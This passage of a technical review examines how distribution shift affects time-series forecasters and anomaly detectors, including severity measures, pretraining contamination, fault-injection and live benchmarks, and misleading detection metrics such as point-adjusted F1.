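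In seven of the nine cases, both models did as well as before or better. The off-peak shifts had the highest severity in every dataset, and errors fell in all three. The largest increase in error came on LargeST-SD weekends, which had the lowest severity in that dataset. Those weekends also ranked lowest by the KS statistic and by the difference in means.

Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between severity and the change in error was −0.47. With so few cases, this could easily be chance (p = 0.20), so the experiment doesn't show that severe shifts are safer. Part of the pattern arises because quiet traffic is easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured each model's error relative to that of a historical average, the correlation was 0.02, but LargeST-SD weekends remained the worst case.

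Some individual results are less certain. Resampling whole days gave a range of 13% to 45% for Chronos-2's increase on LargeST-SD weekends, but −2% to 20% for TimesFM's. Grouping the sensors differently turned the improvement on other LargeST-SD sensors into a loss. During off-peak hours on LargeST-SD, when counts are low, Chronos-2's relative error rose by 63% although its absolute error fell.

### What normalisation explains

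Both forecasters normalise each input window, so raising every reading by $b$ leaves their errors unchanged, while the Wasserstein distance grows to $|b|$. Within each dataset, the Wasserstein distance ranked the shifts in the same order as the difference in means did, so it was mostly measuring changes in level that the models remove.

This explains why a severe shift can be harmless, but it doesn't explain the failure on weekends. If level and scale were the only problem, measuring severity on normalised windows should have helped, but the rank correlation across all 18 combinations of model and shift was −0.51 with raw readings and −0.56 with normalised ones.

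The length of the input window may better explain the failure. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. On LargeST-SD, 512 readings cover 128 hours. At eight on a Saturday morning, the window reaches back to the start of Monday, so it contains five weekdays and no earlier Saturday. By Sunday, it contains a full Saturday, which resembles a Sunday more than a weekday does. A window longer than a week would test this explanation, but Bishi and colleagues reported only shorter alternatives.

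### Attempts to repair the weekend forecasts

They tried several other remedies, including a test-time adapter called TTRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to Chronos-2 and updates them with one gradient step on each input window. It learned its starting weights from weekday data. The loss fell by 13.1% on weekdays held out for validation but rose by 8.3% on weekends.

What worked better was to choose the model by the timestamp. For weekdays and weekends separately, Bishi and colleagues picked whichever of Chronos-2, TimesFM and a historical average had the lowest error on validation data. The rule chose Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. These are the errors on LargeST-SD weekends, in vehicles per 15 minutes:

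| Forecaster | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2 with TTRA | 27.80 |
| Chronos-2 with a 48-hour window | 26.80 |
| TimesFM | 23.82 |
| Model chosen by timestamp | 21.57 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays only | 24.67 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on all days | 16.21 |

Over the whole test period, the timestamp rule had an error of 20.46, compared with 21.70 for Chronos-2 and 22.20 for TimesFM. The rule requires validation data from both kinds of day, and someone has to know in advance that the distinction matters.

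Graph WaveNet, a network trained on data from these road sensors, did much better still, as long as its training data included weekends. With training sets of equal size, its weekend error was 15.35 after training on a random mix of days and 29.27 after training on weekdays alone. If an operator has a few months of data from every regime, training a model on that data may be more worthwhile than adapting a pretrained one.

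### Evidence that distance predicts error

Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared 30 datasets from fields such as electricity, traffic and web use, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From each dataset they drew 20,000 windows of 48 steps and computed the mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the windows. Their distance between datasets $X$ and $Y$ treats both as normal distributions:

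$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_X+\Sigma_Y-2\,(\Sigma_X\Sigma_Y)^{1/2}\right).$$

They then trained the forecasters Lag-Llama and PatchTST on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. For models trained on a traffic or an electricity dataset, the correlation between distance and loss was above 0.60. They chose these two examples to represent the results, but the correlation was negative for some other training datasets, such as hourly Uber trips.

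*DISC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same authors, found a weaker relation. It tested ten distance measures with Lag-Llama and another forecaster, Time-MoE, each with and without further training on the target dataset. The correlation between Wasserstein distance and error ranged from 0.01 to 0.52 across the four settings, with a mean of 0.33. A different measure did best in each setting. Part of the drop may come from less precise estimates, since the study used only 100 windows of 16 steps per dataset.

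A learned combination of the measures raised the mean correlation to 0.60 on 14 held-out datasets. But learning the combination required actual forecast errors for many pairs of other datasets. Liu and colleagues also point out that the correlations partly reflect how hard each target dataset is to forecast. An erratic series may be both far from the training data and difficult for any model, even one trained on that series.

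These findings are compatible with those of Bishi and colleagues because the comparisons differ in two ways. Web traffic and electricity use differ in rhythm and shape as well as level, whereas the weekdays and weekends of one road network differ mostly in level, at least by these measures. The distance used by Chen and colleagues also includes the covariance between time steps, so it reflects some of the order that a distance between single readings ignores. It may therefore be useful for shortlisting datasets to train a forecaster, but not for predicting on which days of the week the forecaster will perform poorly.

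There is also little evidence from anomaly detection that more severe shifts do more harm. Mou and colleagues grouped the series in two server benchmarks by the PSI between training and test data. Their detector, MORA, was equally or more accurate in the groups with higher PSI. MORA is designed to withstand drift, so other detectors might behave differently.

### Reading shifts from a model's internal representation

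A pretrained model turns each window into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it makes a forecast. In *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) tested how well a shift can be identified from the embedding. They generated four kinds of window: no change, a jump in the mean halfway through, a change in variance halfway through, and a steady trend. They then used a linear classifier to identify the kind of window from the embedding alone.

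For comparison, they trained a similar classifier on ordinary statistics, including the mean, standard deviation, slope and autocorrelation of the window. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the four kinds, where guessing would score about 0.25. In units of the signal's standard deviation, the jumps in the mean were about 2.7 to 8 for strong shifts, 0.7 to 2 for moderate ones and 0.3 to 1 for weak ones:

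| Shift | Input | 64 steps | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Chronos-2 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Strong | Statistics | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Moderate | Chronos-2 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Moderate | Statistics | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Weak | Chronos-2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Weak | Statistics | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

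Simple statistics were enough for strong shifts, but Chronos-2 did better on weaker ones, especially in long windows. Two other pretrained models, MOMENT and TOTEM, did worse than Chronos-2 throughout. The comparison did not include an obvious statistic, the difference between the two halves of the window, which might have narrowed the gap between simple statistics and Chronos-2.

Longer windows help because they contain more readings from before and after the jump. But this experiment always placed the jump in the middle of the window. In a live stream, a jump takes 32 steps to reach the middle of a 64-step window and 256 steps to reach the middle of a 512-step window, so the better score comes with a longer delay.

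The embeddings also contain information about the order of readings. A linear model could estimate from Chronos-2's embeddings how strongly each reading depended on the previous one, and its estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true values. But Chronos-2 normalises its input, so once a jump in level has passed right through the window, the model receives the same values as before the jump and its embedding no longer shows the change. Choi and colleagues used only synthetic single-sensor data and did not test whether the detected shifts made forecasts worse.

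### Choosing a measure for the purpose

The KS statistic is a sensible default for raising an alarm on each sensor, with a threshold set from past weeks of normal operation. *Harbormaster* combines it with PSI and reports drift if PSI reaches 0.25, or if PSI reaches 0.1 and the KS test is significant at 5%. Requiring a minimum PSI prevents alarms over changes that are statistically significant but tiny, although the fixed limits suit some sample sizes better than others. Changes in cycle length or in the relation between sensors need separate checks, such as tracking the dominant period and the correlations.

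The Wasserstein distance is useful for diagnosis because it has the same units as the readings, such as bars or litres per second. Comparing it with the difference in means also helps. If the two are nearly equal, most readings have moved in the same direction, as after a recalibration. If the Wasserstein distance is much larger, the spread or shape has changed. An embedding can help distinguish a jump from a trend when the change is weak.

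A forecaster's measured error is the best guide to its future error. Once the forecast horizon has passed, the operator can compare the forecaster's errors with those of a historical average, separately for weekdays, weekends and other known regimes. On LargeST-SD weekends, this comparison would have revealed the problem that all three severity measures missed. The operator can run the same comparison on past data before deployment.

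A classifier's current accuracy is harder to measure because labels may never arrive. Some methods estimate it from old labelled data, but according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most assume, as DEV does, that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. At the pumping station, that assumption would be reasonable after a change in the weather but not after the pump has worn, so a technician would still need to label some recent windows.

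## Testing models under shift

Because severity measures predict errors poorly, engineers have to run a model on shifted data to measure its errors. Usually they train it on the earlier part of a record, test it on the later part and average the errors. At the pumping station, they might train on January to September and test on October to December. With eight-second readings, those three months contain almost a million overlapping windows, so the average looks very precise, but all the windows come from one autumn. If the pumps stayed in good condition throughout, the test doesn't show how large the model's errors would be on worn pumps. Repeating the test with other split dates adds more shifts, but only those that occurred during the record.

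An average error also hides periods when a model performs badly. Suppose a forecaster's squared error is 0.1 in normal operation and 1.0 during incidents, which take up 1% of the time. The average is 0.109. Halving the error during incidents lowers it to 0.104, and so does a 5% improvement in normal operation. *VLBM* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows that training has the same bias, because the effect of incidents on the gradient of the average loss shrinks in proportion to their share $\rho$ of the data.

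### Test data that the model has already seen

Developers of pretrained forecasters often take their training data from the same public archives as the benchmarks. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which the pretraining data of TimesFM and two other models included three test datasets. It reports that their errors were 47% to 184% lower than those of the best models that had not been pretrained on those datasets. No error can be more than 100% lower, so the percentages are probably relative to the smaller error, which would make the three models' errors 32% to 65% lower. Some of that gap may exist because the three models are better forecasters.

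Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, isolated the effect more carefully. They compared 299 windows from rain gauges whose records they found, value by value, in Chronos's training files with 300 windows from neighbouring gauges outside those files, over the same years. Chronos forecast rainfall slightly worse at the gauges in its training data, but rainfall there was also harder to forecast, according to a measure that uses no model. After adjusting for this difference, Yang and colleagues estimated that the advantage from having seen the data was at most about 5%, or 6% if nearby gauges count as one observation because they record the same storms.

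A second experiment suggests why the advantage was so small. Yang and colleagues inserted copies of windows into the training data of six models and continued training. Five models forecast the copied windows measurably better only after 8 to 80 exposures, and Moirai showed no effect after 320. In its original training, Chronos was probably trained on each day of the gauge records only about once.

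The limit of about 5% applies to one family of models and one variable, so contamination may matter more for other models or variables. The comparison of gauges also does not measure indirect leakage, where a model has seen related series from the same period, because both groups of gauges recorded the same regional weather. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on such series changed a small model's error by about 12%.

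Testing only on data recorded after a model's release avoids contamination but introduces another shift. At the neighbouring gauges, rainfall had changed between 2010–2014 and the period from June 2024 onwards, and Chronos's loss was about 8% lower in the later period, although it had trained on neither record.

The rain gauge data also show that a model's measured error can be the same as that of a much larger model. About 73% of days were dry, so models of every size gave a median forecast of zero on most days. A Chronos model with 20 million parameters had exactly the same scaled absolute error as much larger versions on at least 97% of windows.

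### Injected faults

Engineers can create shifts that a record does not contain by altering the test data. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, built a benchmark of this kind, with four types of fault:

- A time-warped shock adds a spike, a burst or a brief offset to one sensor and then moves or stretches it in time, as when a logger stores readings late.
- A dependency fracture adds a common event to several related sensors, but with the wrong delays, strengths or signs. At the pumping station, flow might fall when the pressure shows a pump starting.
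- A regime transition gives the signal a new trend, level, period and noise from some point onwards, and removes blocks of readings around the switch.
- A cascading failure makes one sensor drift, saturate, freeze or report only coarse values. The error spreads with a delay to dependent sensors, which also lose readings.

Each type has five difficulty levels. For a regime transition, the difficulty is a weighted sum of the size of the change, the amount of missing data, how close the switch is to the end of the window, and how strongly the gaps cluster around the switch.

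A fault in a quiet stretch might hardly affect the forecast, so the benchmark scores every candidate stretch $W$ of the input and chooses among the highest-scoring ones:

$$S(W) = \lambda_1 S_{\text{cp}} + \lambda_2 S_{\text{per}} + \lambda_3 S_{\text{var}} + \lambda_4 S_{\text{pred}}.$$

One term is large if the stretch contains a change point, another if it lies near a peak or trough of the cycle, a third if it varies strongly, and the fourth if hiding it changes a reference model's forecast. The weights $\lambda$ differ between types of fault.

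Each model forecasts 96 steps from a clean window of 336 steps and from a faulted copy of it. The robustness ratio is the squared error with the faulted input divided by the error with the clean one, so a ratio of 1 means that the fault made no difference. Zhao and colleagues call a ratio of 10 or more a catastrophic failure. They tested 21 models on six datasets, with 20 pairs of windows for every combination of dataset, fault and difficulty. The table shows ten of the models:

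| Model | Clean error | Faulted error | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
| TCN (convolutional) | 0.874 | 7.39 | 7.9 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 |
| Repeat the last reading | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 66.9 | 197 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
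| Chronos (pretrained) | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |

The ratios are averages over the datasets, so they differ from the quotient of the two error columns.

TimesFM had the second-lowest error on clean data but the highest robustness ratio, meaning its error grew the most in relative terms under faults. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness was −0.54 (p = 0.011). However, measuring robustness by the relative increase in error puts accurate models at a disadvantage. If a fault adds 1 to the squared error, it triples an error of 0.5 but only doubles an error of 1. When the models are ranked by average faulted error instead, the correlation with clean accuracy is only 0.05. Clean accuracy therefore did not predict accuracy under these faults, but the results do not show that accurate models generally do worse.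 The pretrained models were fragile by either measure, since they also had the three highest average faulted errors.

The increase in error depended greatly on the type of fault. Time-warped shocks and dependency fractures raised every model's median error by 18% or less, and the models ranked nearly the same as on clean data. Regime transitions raised median error by 9% for the LSTM and by 87,000% for TimesFM. All 884 catastrophic failures occurred under regime transitions and cascading failures.

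Part of this contrast reflects how Zhao and colleagues constructed the faults, because the difficulty levels have no common scale across types. For example, shocks and fractures did not change the median error of the forecaster that repeats the last reading, so they usually did not affect the end of the window. But the forecaster's average error over all four types rose by 128, which on standardised data means that the last reading was typically off by about 11 standard deviations. A simple range check would catch many such readings before they reached the forecaster.

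### A wrong reading or a changed process

Every TS-Fault test corrupts the input but keeps the original, clean future values as the target. This is a suitable way to simulate a broken sensor, which leaves the underlying process unchanged, but not a real change in the process, which would also alter the future values.

Suppose the pressure readings rise from 50 to 70 and stay there throughout the input window. One forecaster continues from the window's level, as instance normalisation encourages, while another always returns to the training mean of 50. Their errors depend on what caused the rise:

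| Forecaster | Faulty sensor, true pressure still 50 | New pump, true pressure now 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues from the window's level | 20 | 0 |
| Returns to the training mean | 0 | 20 |

TS-Fault tests only the faulty sensor, even when it simulates a new regime. A model that ignored its input would have a perfect robustness ratio of 1. Low sensitivity to the input probably explains part of the recurrent networks' success. The hidden state from which an LSTM or GRU makes its forecast stays between −1 and 1, so an extreme reading can move the forecast only by a limited amount. Forecasters that restore the window's level pass any displacement of that level on to the forecast in full.

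TS-Fault tests how forecasters handle bad readings better than it tests how they handle drift. To test for a changed process, engineers can apply the same alteration to the input and the target. Comparing the results with those from altering only the input shows whether a forecaster tends to mistake bad readings for drift or drift for bad readings.

### Scoring forecasts as the data arrive

A live benchmark collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, so models cannot have trained on the test values. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses 17 public data streams, including river flow, air quality, available rental bikes and market prices. The system records both when each reading was measured and when it became public, and a forecast may use only readings that are public when the forecast is made. A model that joins later receives no scores for earlier periods.

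Wen and colleagues compared eight pretrained forecasters and four classical methods. For point forecasts, they used the root mean square error (RMSE). For forecasts with a range of possible outcomes, they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalises ranges that are too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place. The table shows average ranks among the 12 methods, where lower is better:

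| Model | Rank by RMSE | Rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 3.15 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 7.10 | 3.90 |
| Value from one season earlier | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

The CRPS ranking is the same on three static benchmarks but differs from the ranking on the live benchmark. On the static benchmarks, Chronos-2 is first, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 are next, and Chronos-Bolt and Sundial are near the bottom. By RMSE, however, Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 also led the live benchmark, so the order reverses only for the predicted ranges.

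Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal largely to robustness under drift, because Moirai-2.0 also had the most stable daily scores. But Toto-1.0 came second by CRPS even though its scores were among the least stable. Another possible cause is that the system constructs an approximate range for any model that returns only a point forecast, which could lower the rank of a model with good point forecasts.

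Chronos-2 and TiRex produced much more reliable prediction intervals in another test. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) measured how often the true value fell outside intervals that should miss 20% of the time. On traffic counts recorded every second, Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within six percentage points of that target at all horizons. TimesFM's intervals missed 93% of the values at a horizon of 1,800 seconds, but that figure comes from two forecasts at most, because the test design can't fit more of that length into the 7,478-second record.

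The main table of live results also covers only one month, from 1 June to 1 July 2026, so it does not test how the methods handle a change of season. It includes only the 10 streams without gaps. If the 12 methods were ranked at random on each stream, each method's average rank would still have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the order of the top three by RMSE means little.

Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS each led one of four weekly rankings by CRPS, but none of them led the monthly table on that metric. If the week numbers follow the calendar, the weekly rankings run from 29 June to 26 July and hardly overlap with the main results. The changes in the lead could come from drift, chance or changes in the system. A longer record, which the benchmark's design allows, should help to separate these causes.

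### Scoring abnormal periods separately

Zhang and colleagues scored forecasts only during rare events, so that results from ordinary periods would not hide the errors. They matched five-minute readings from 365 road sensors in California with police reports of incidents and official records of lane closures. They used these reports and records only to select the test periods, not to train the models. Each model received the last 96 readings and forecast the next 12 to 96.

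On four standard traffic datasets, the forecaster DUET had the lowest absolute error of the 12 existing methods. During incidents, it was still the best of them at forecasting traffic flow, with an error of 0.190, but the worst at forecasting speed, with an error of 0.580 compared with 0.364 for the best, TimeMixer++. The standard datasets come from other roads, so the incidents may not explain the whole difference in results. Comparing errors on the same sensors in normal and abnormal periods would settle this.

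Zhang and colleagues designed the test for events that have already left a trace in the input window. No forecaster can predict a crash from earlier traffic counts, so errors just before an event are a poor measure of a model's quality. The length of the window determines how much of the early disturbance the model receives.

### Misleading scores for anomaly detectors

Detectors need different measures, and for years a popular one, the point-adjusted F1 score, gave high marks to random guesses, because one flagged reading earns credit for the whole anomaly. Suppose a record of 10,000 readings contains ten anomalies of 100 readings each, and a detector flags 2% of all readings at random. The chance that it hits a given anomaly at least once is

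$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

With point adjustment, the detector gets credit for about 867 anomalous readings against 180 false alarms, which gives a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.87 and an F1 score of 0.85. Without the adjustment, it finds 20 anomalous readings and its F1 score is 0.03. Longer anomalies make the distortion worse. For a single anomaly of 1,000 readings, random flags on 0.5% of the record give an adjusted score of about 0.97. *Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that published adjusted scores already exceed 0.97 on three common benchmarks, so these scores can hardly separate good detectors from random ones.

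Researchers often report the ordinary F1 score at the best threshold. Finding that threshold requires the labels, as Perfect Point does. AUROC and AUPRC need no threshold, but they score each reading separately, so an alarm a few seconds before the labelled start of a fault counts as false.

The volume under the surface (VUS) allows for such imprecise labels. It places a buffer of width $w$ around each anomaly, gives partial credit for alarms inside it and averages over many widths. *LEAP* (2026) writes the version based on precision and recall as

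$$\text{VUS-PR} = \frac{1}{2\ell}\int_0^{2\ell} \text{AUPRC}(w)\,dw,$$

where $\ell$ is the dominant period of the first sensor, with a cap for long periods. The choice of the first sensor is arbitrary when signals have different periods. At the pumping station, a period of 96 readings would allow buffers of up to 192 readings, or 26 minutes, around a two-minute blockage.

A wider buffer also makes it easier to earn credit by chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) therefore rescales a score $V$ by the score expected from a random detector:

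$$\operatorname{Adj}(V) = \frac{V - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}{V_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}.$$

The same correction helps with AUPRC, whose chance level is the share of readings that are anomalous. In the PSM server dataset, 28% of test readings are anomalous, so an AUPRC of 0.30 is barely better than chance, and the corrected score is 0.03. In the SMD server dataset, where 4% are anomalous, the corrected score for the same AUPRC is 0.27.

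Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested how well random scores can do on the newer measures. A single random run rarely came close to the best real detector, but on some measures the best of several runs came close more often. On affiliation F1, which is based on the distance between alarms and anomalies, the best of three random runs reached 90% of the top detector's score on a quarter of the series. On measures in the AUROC family, this took about ten runs. Scores on measures based on precision and recall, including VUS-PR, hardly rose with the number of runs, so these measures are the safer choice, provided that the chance level is reported with them.

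### What the benchmark anomalies contain

A good measure cannot make up for unsuitable test anomalies. In *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026) examined 373 labelled anomalies of at least ten readings in eight benchmarks. They compared each anomaly with the 300 normal readings before it, checking whether any single sensor moved more than three standard deviations from its mean and whether the correlation between any two sensors changed by more than 0.1. Every anomaly that changed a correlation also had a deviation in at least one sensor.

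That finding alone is weak evidence, because the test for single sensors is easy to pass. With 38 independent, normally distributed sensors and 100 time steps, at least one of the 3,800 readings would almost certainly exceed three standard deviations by chance. It is more convincing that on six of the eight benchmarks, at least one sensor exceeded the limit for 79% to 100% of the average anomaly's duration, compared with about 10% expected by chance with 38 sensors. Even with much stricter limits, at most 34 of the 373 anomalies showed only a changed relation between sensors.

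To check that joint models can detect changes in how sensors relate to one another, Pinet and colleagues simulated nine sensors and altered only those relations. When some sensors' signals were shifted in time, a linear autoencoder that received all the sensors together reached an AUPRC of 0.89. A version that treated each sensor separately reached 0.17, close to the chance level of 0.15. The advantage disappeared on real benchmarks, where a joint version of the detector CrossAD did no better than the separate version on any of seven datasets. On GECCO, a water dataset, the joint version had a VUS-PR of 0.08, compared with 0.62 for the separate version.

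The benchmarks therefore give almost no information about how well a model detects faults such as pump wear, where pressure and flow are each normal but their combination is not. An operator can test a model for this by shifting one sensor's recording in time, as in the simulation.

The choice of window and data can also decide the outcome of a comparison. CrossAD's score on GECCO ranged from 0.07 to 0.62 when Pinet and colleagues varied the model's size and used windows of 16 to 128 readings. The usual CrossAD protocol keeps only the first of 55 channels in the Mars rover data, so results on the same dataset may come from very different inputs.

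The split between training and test data also affects the results. Pinet and colleagues cite an audit that rejected SWaT, WADI and two spacecraft datasets for general comparisons, partly because the test data had shifted from the training data. Such a shift is useful for testing adaptation, but when a detector does badly, it is hard to tell whether it failed to recognise faults or to cope with the new normal state. The share of anomalies in the test data can also distort the results. In the cloud-computing dataset MSDS, 72% of test readings are labelled anomalous, because an incident on any machine marks the whole time step. Flagging every reading therefore gives an F1 score of 0.84 without point adjustment.

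### Detectors with corrupted readings and in new domains

Wei and colleagues tested ten detectors on five datasets after corrupting the test data in three ways. They added random noise, set 10% to 50% of the channels to zero, or moved the data by two to ten time steps. The table shows the VUS based on AUROC, for which random scores give roughly 0.5, for six of the detectors:

| Detector | Clean data | Noise | Lost channels | Time shift |
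|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCG-MSD | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.673 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.624 | 0.607 | 0.585 | 0.624 |
| TimesNet | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.584 | 0.599 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.613 | 0.585 | 0.583 | 0.613 |
| iTransformer | 0.601 | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.600 |
| Linear autoregression | 0.550 | 0.555 | 0.551 | 0.549 |

Wei and colleagues' own detector, CCG-MSD, ranked first throughout, and the old LSTM autoencoder came second overall. Linear autoregression kept all of its clean score under noise, but only because that score was so low. Wei and colleagues therefore rank detectors by their score on corrupted data rather than by the share of the clean score they keep, which avoids the problem with TS-Fault's ratios.

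The time shifts barely harmed any detector. Moving the whole test record by a few steps preserves every pattern and every relation between sensors, and the VUS buffer tolerates small timing errors. Delaying only some of the sensors would have been a harder test.

CCG-MSD's lead is hard to interpret, partly because its active components, training time and smoothing differed between datasets. On the SMD servers, removing any one component lowered the score by 8 to 9 points, and so did starting with a denser graph of sensor relations. Because these losses are so similar, they are hard to attribute to the components and may come from differences in tuning.

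Wei and colleagues also trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the other four, which range from servers to spacecraft. CCG-MSD had the highest average score on the dataset it was trained on, 0.669, but the lowest of the ten detectors on the others, 0.533. After training on SMD, for example, it scored 0.765 there and 0.339 on MSDS, well below chance. The comparison uses one random seed, and the detectors handled different numbers of channels in different ways. CCG-MSD even adjusted some of its parameters to unlabelled data from the new domain. Still, the result suggests that a detector's score on a familiar dataset is a poor basis for choosing it for a new site.

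### What a sound test reports

- Separate errors for normal operation, known regimes and incidents. DUET's good average on ordinary traffic gave no hint of its poor speed forecasts during incidents.
- The number of separate periods and changes behind each result. Two forecasts decided TimesFM's interval score at the longest horizon.
- For pretrained models, whether the test data could have been in the training data, and for newer data, whether they are easier to forecast. The rainfall after 2024 was.
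- Absolute errors beside any robustness ratio, since ratios favour models that were inaccurate to begin with.
- Results for faulty readings with an unchanged future and for a changed process with a changed future. A forecaster can pass either test by failing the other.
- The scores of a random detector and of one that flags everything. Without them, an F1 score of 0.84 on MSDS looks impressive.
- The window length, the channels used and the tuning of every method. On GECCO, window length and model size alone separated a useless detector from a good one.
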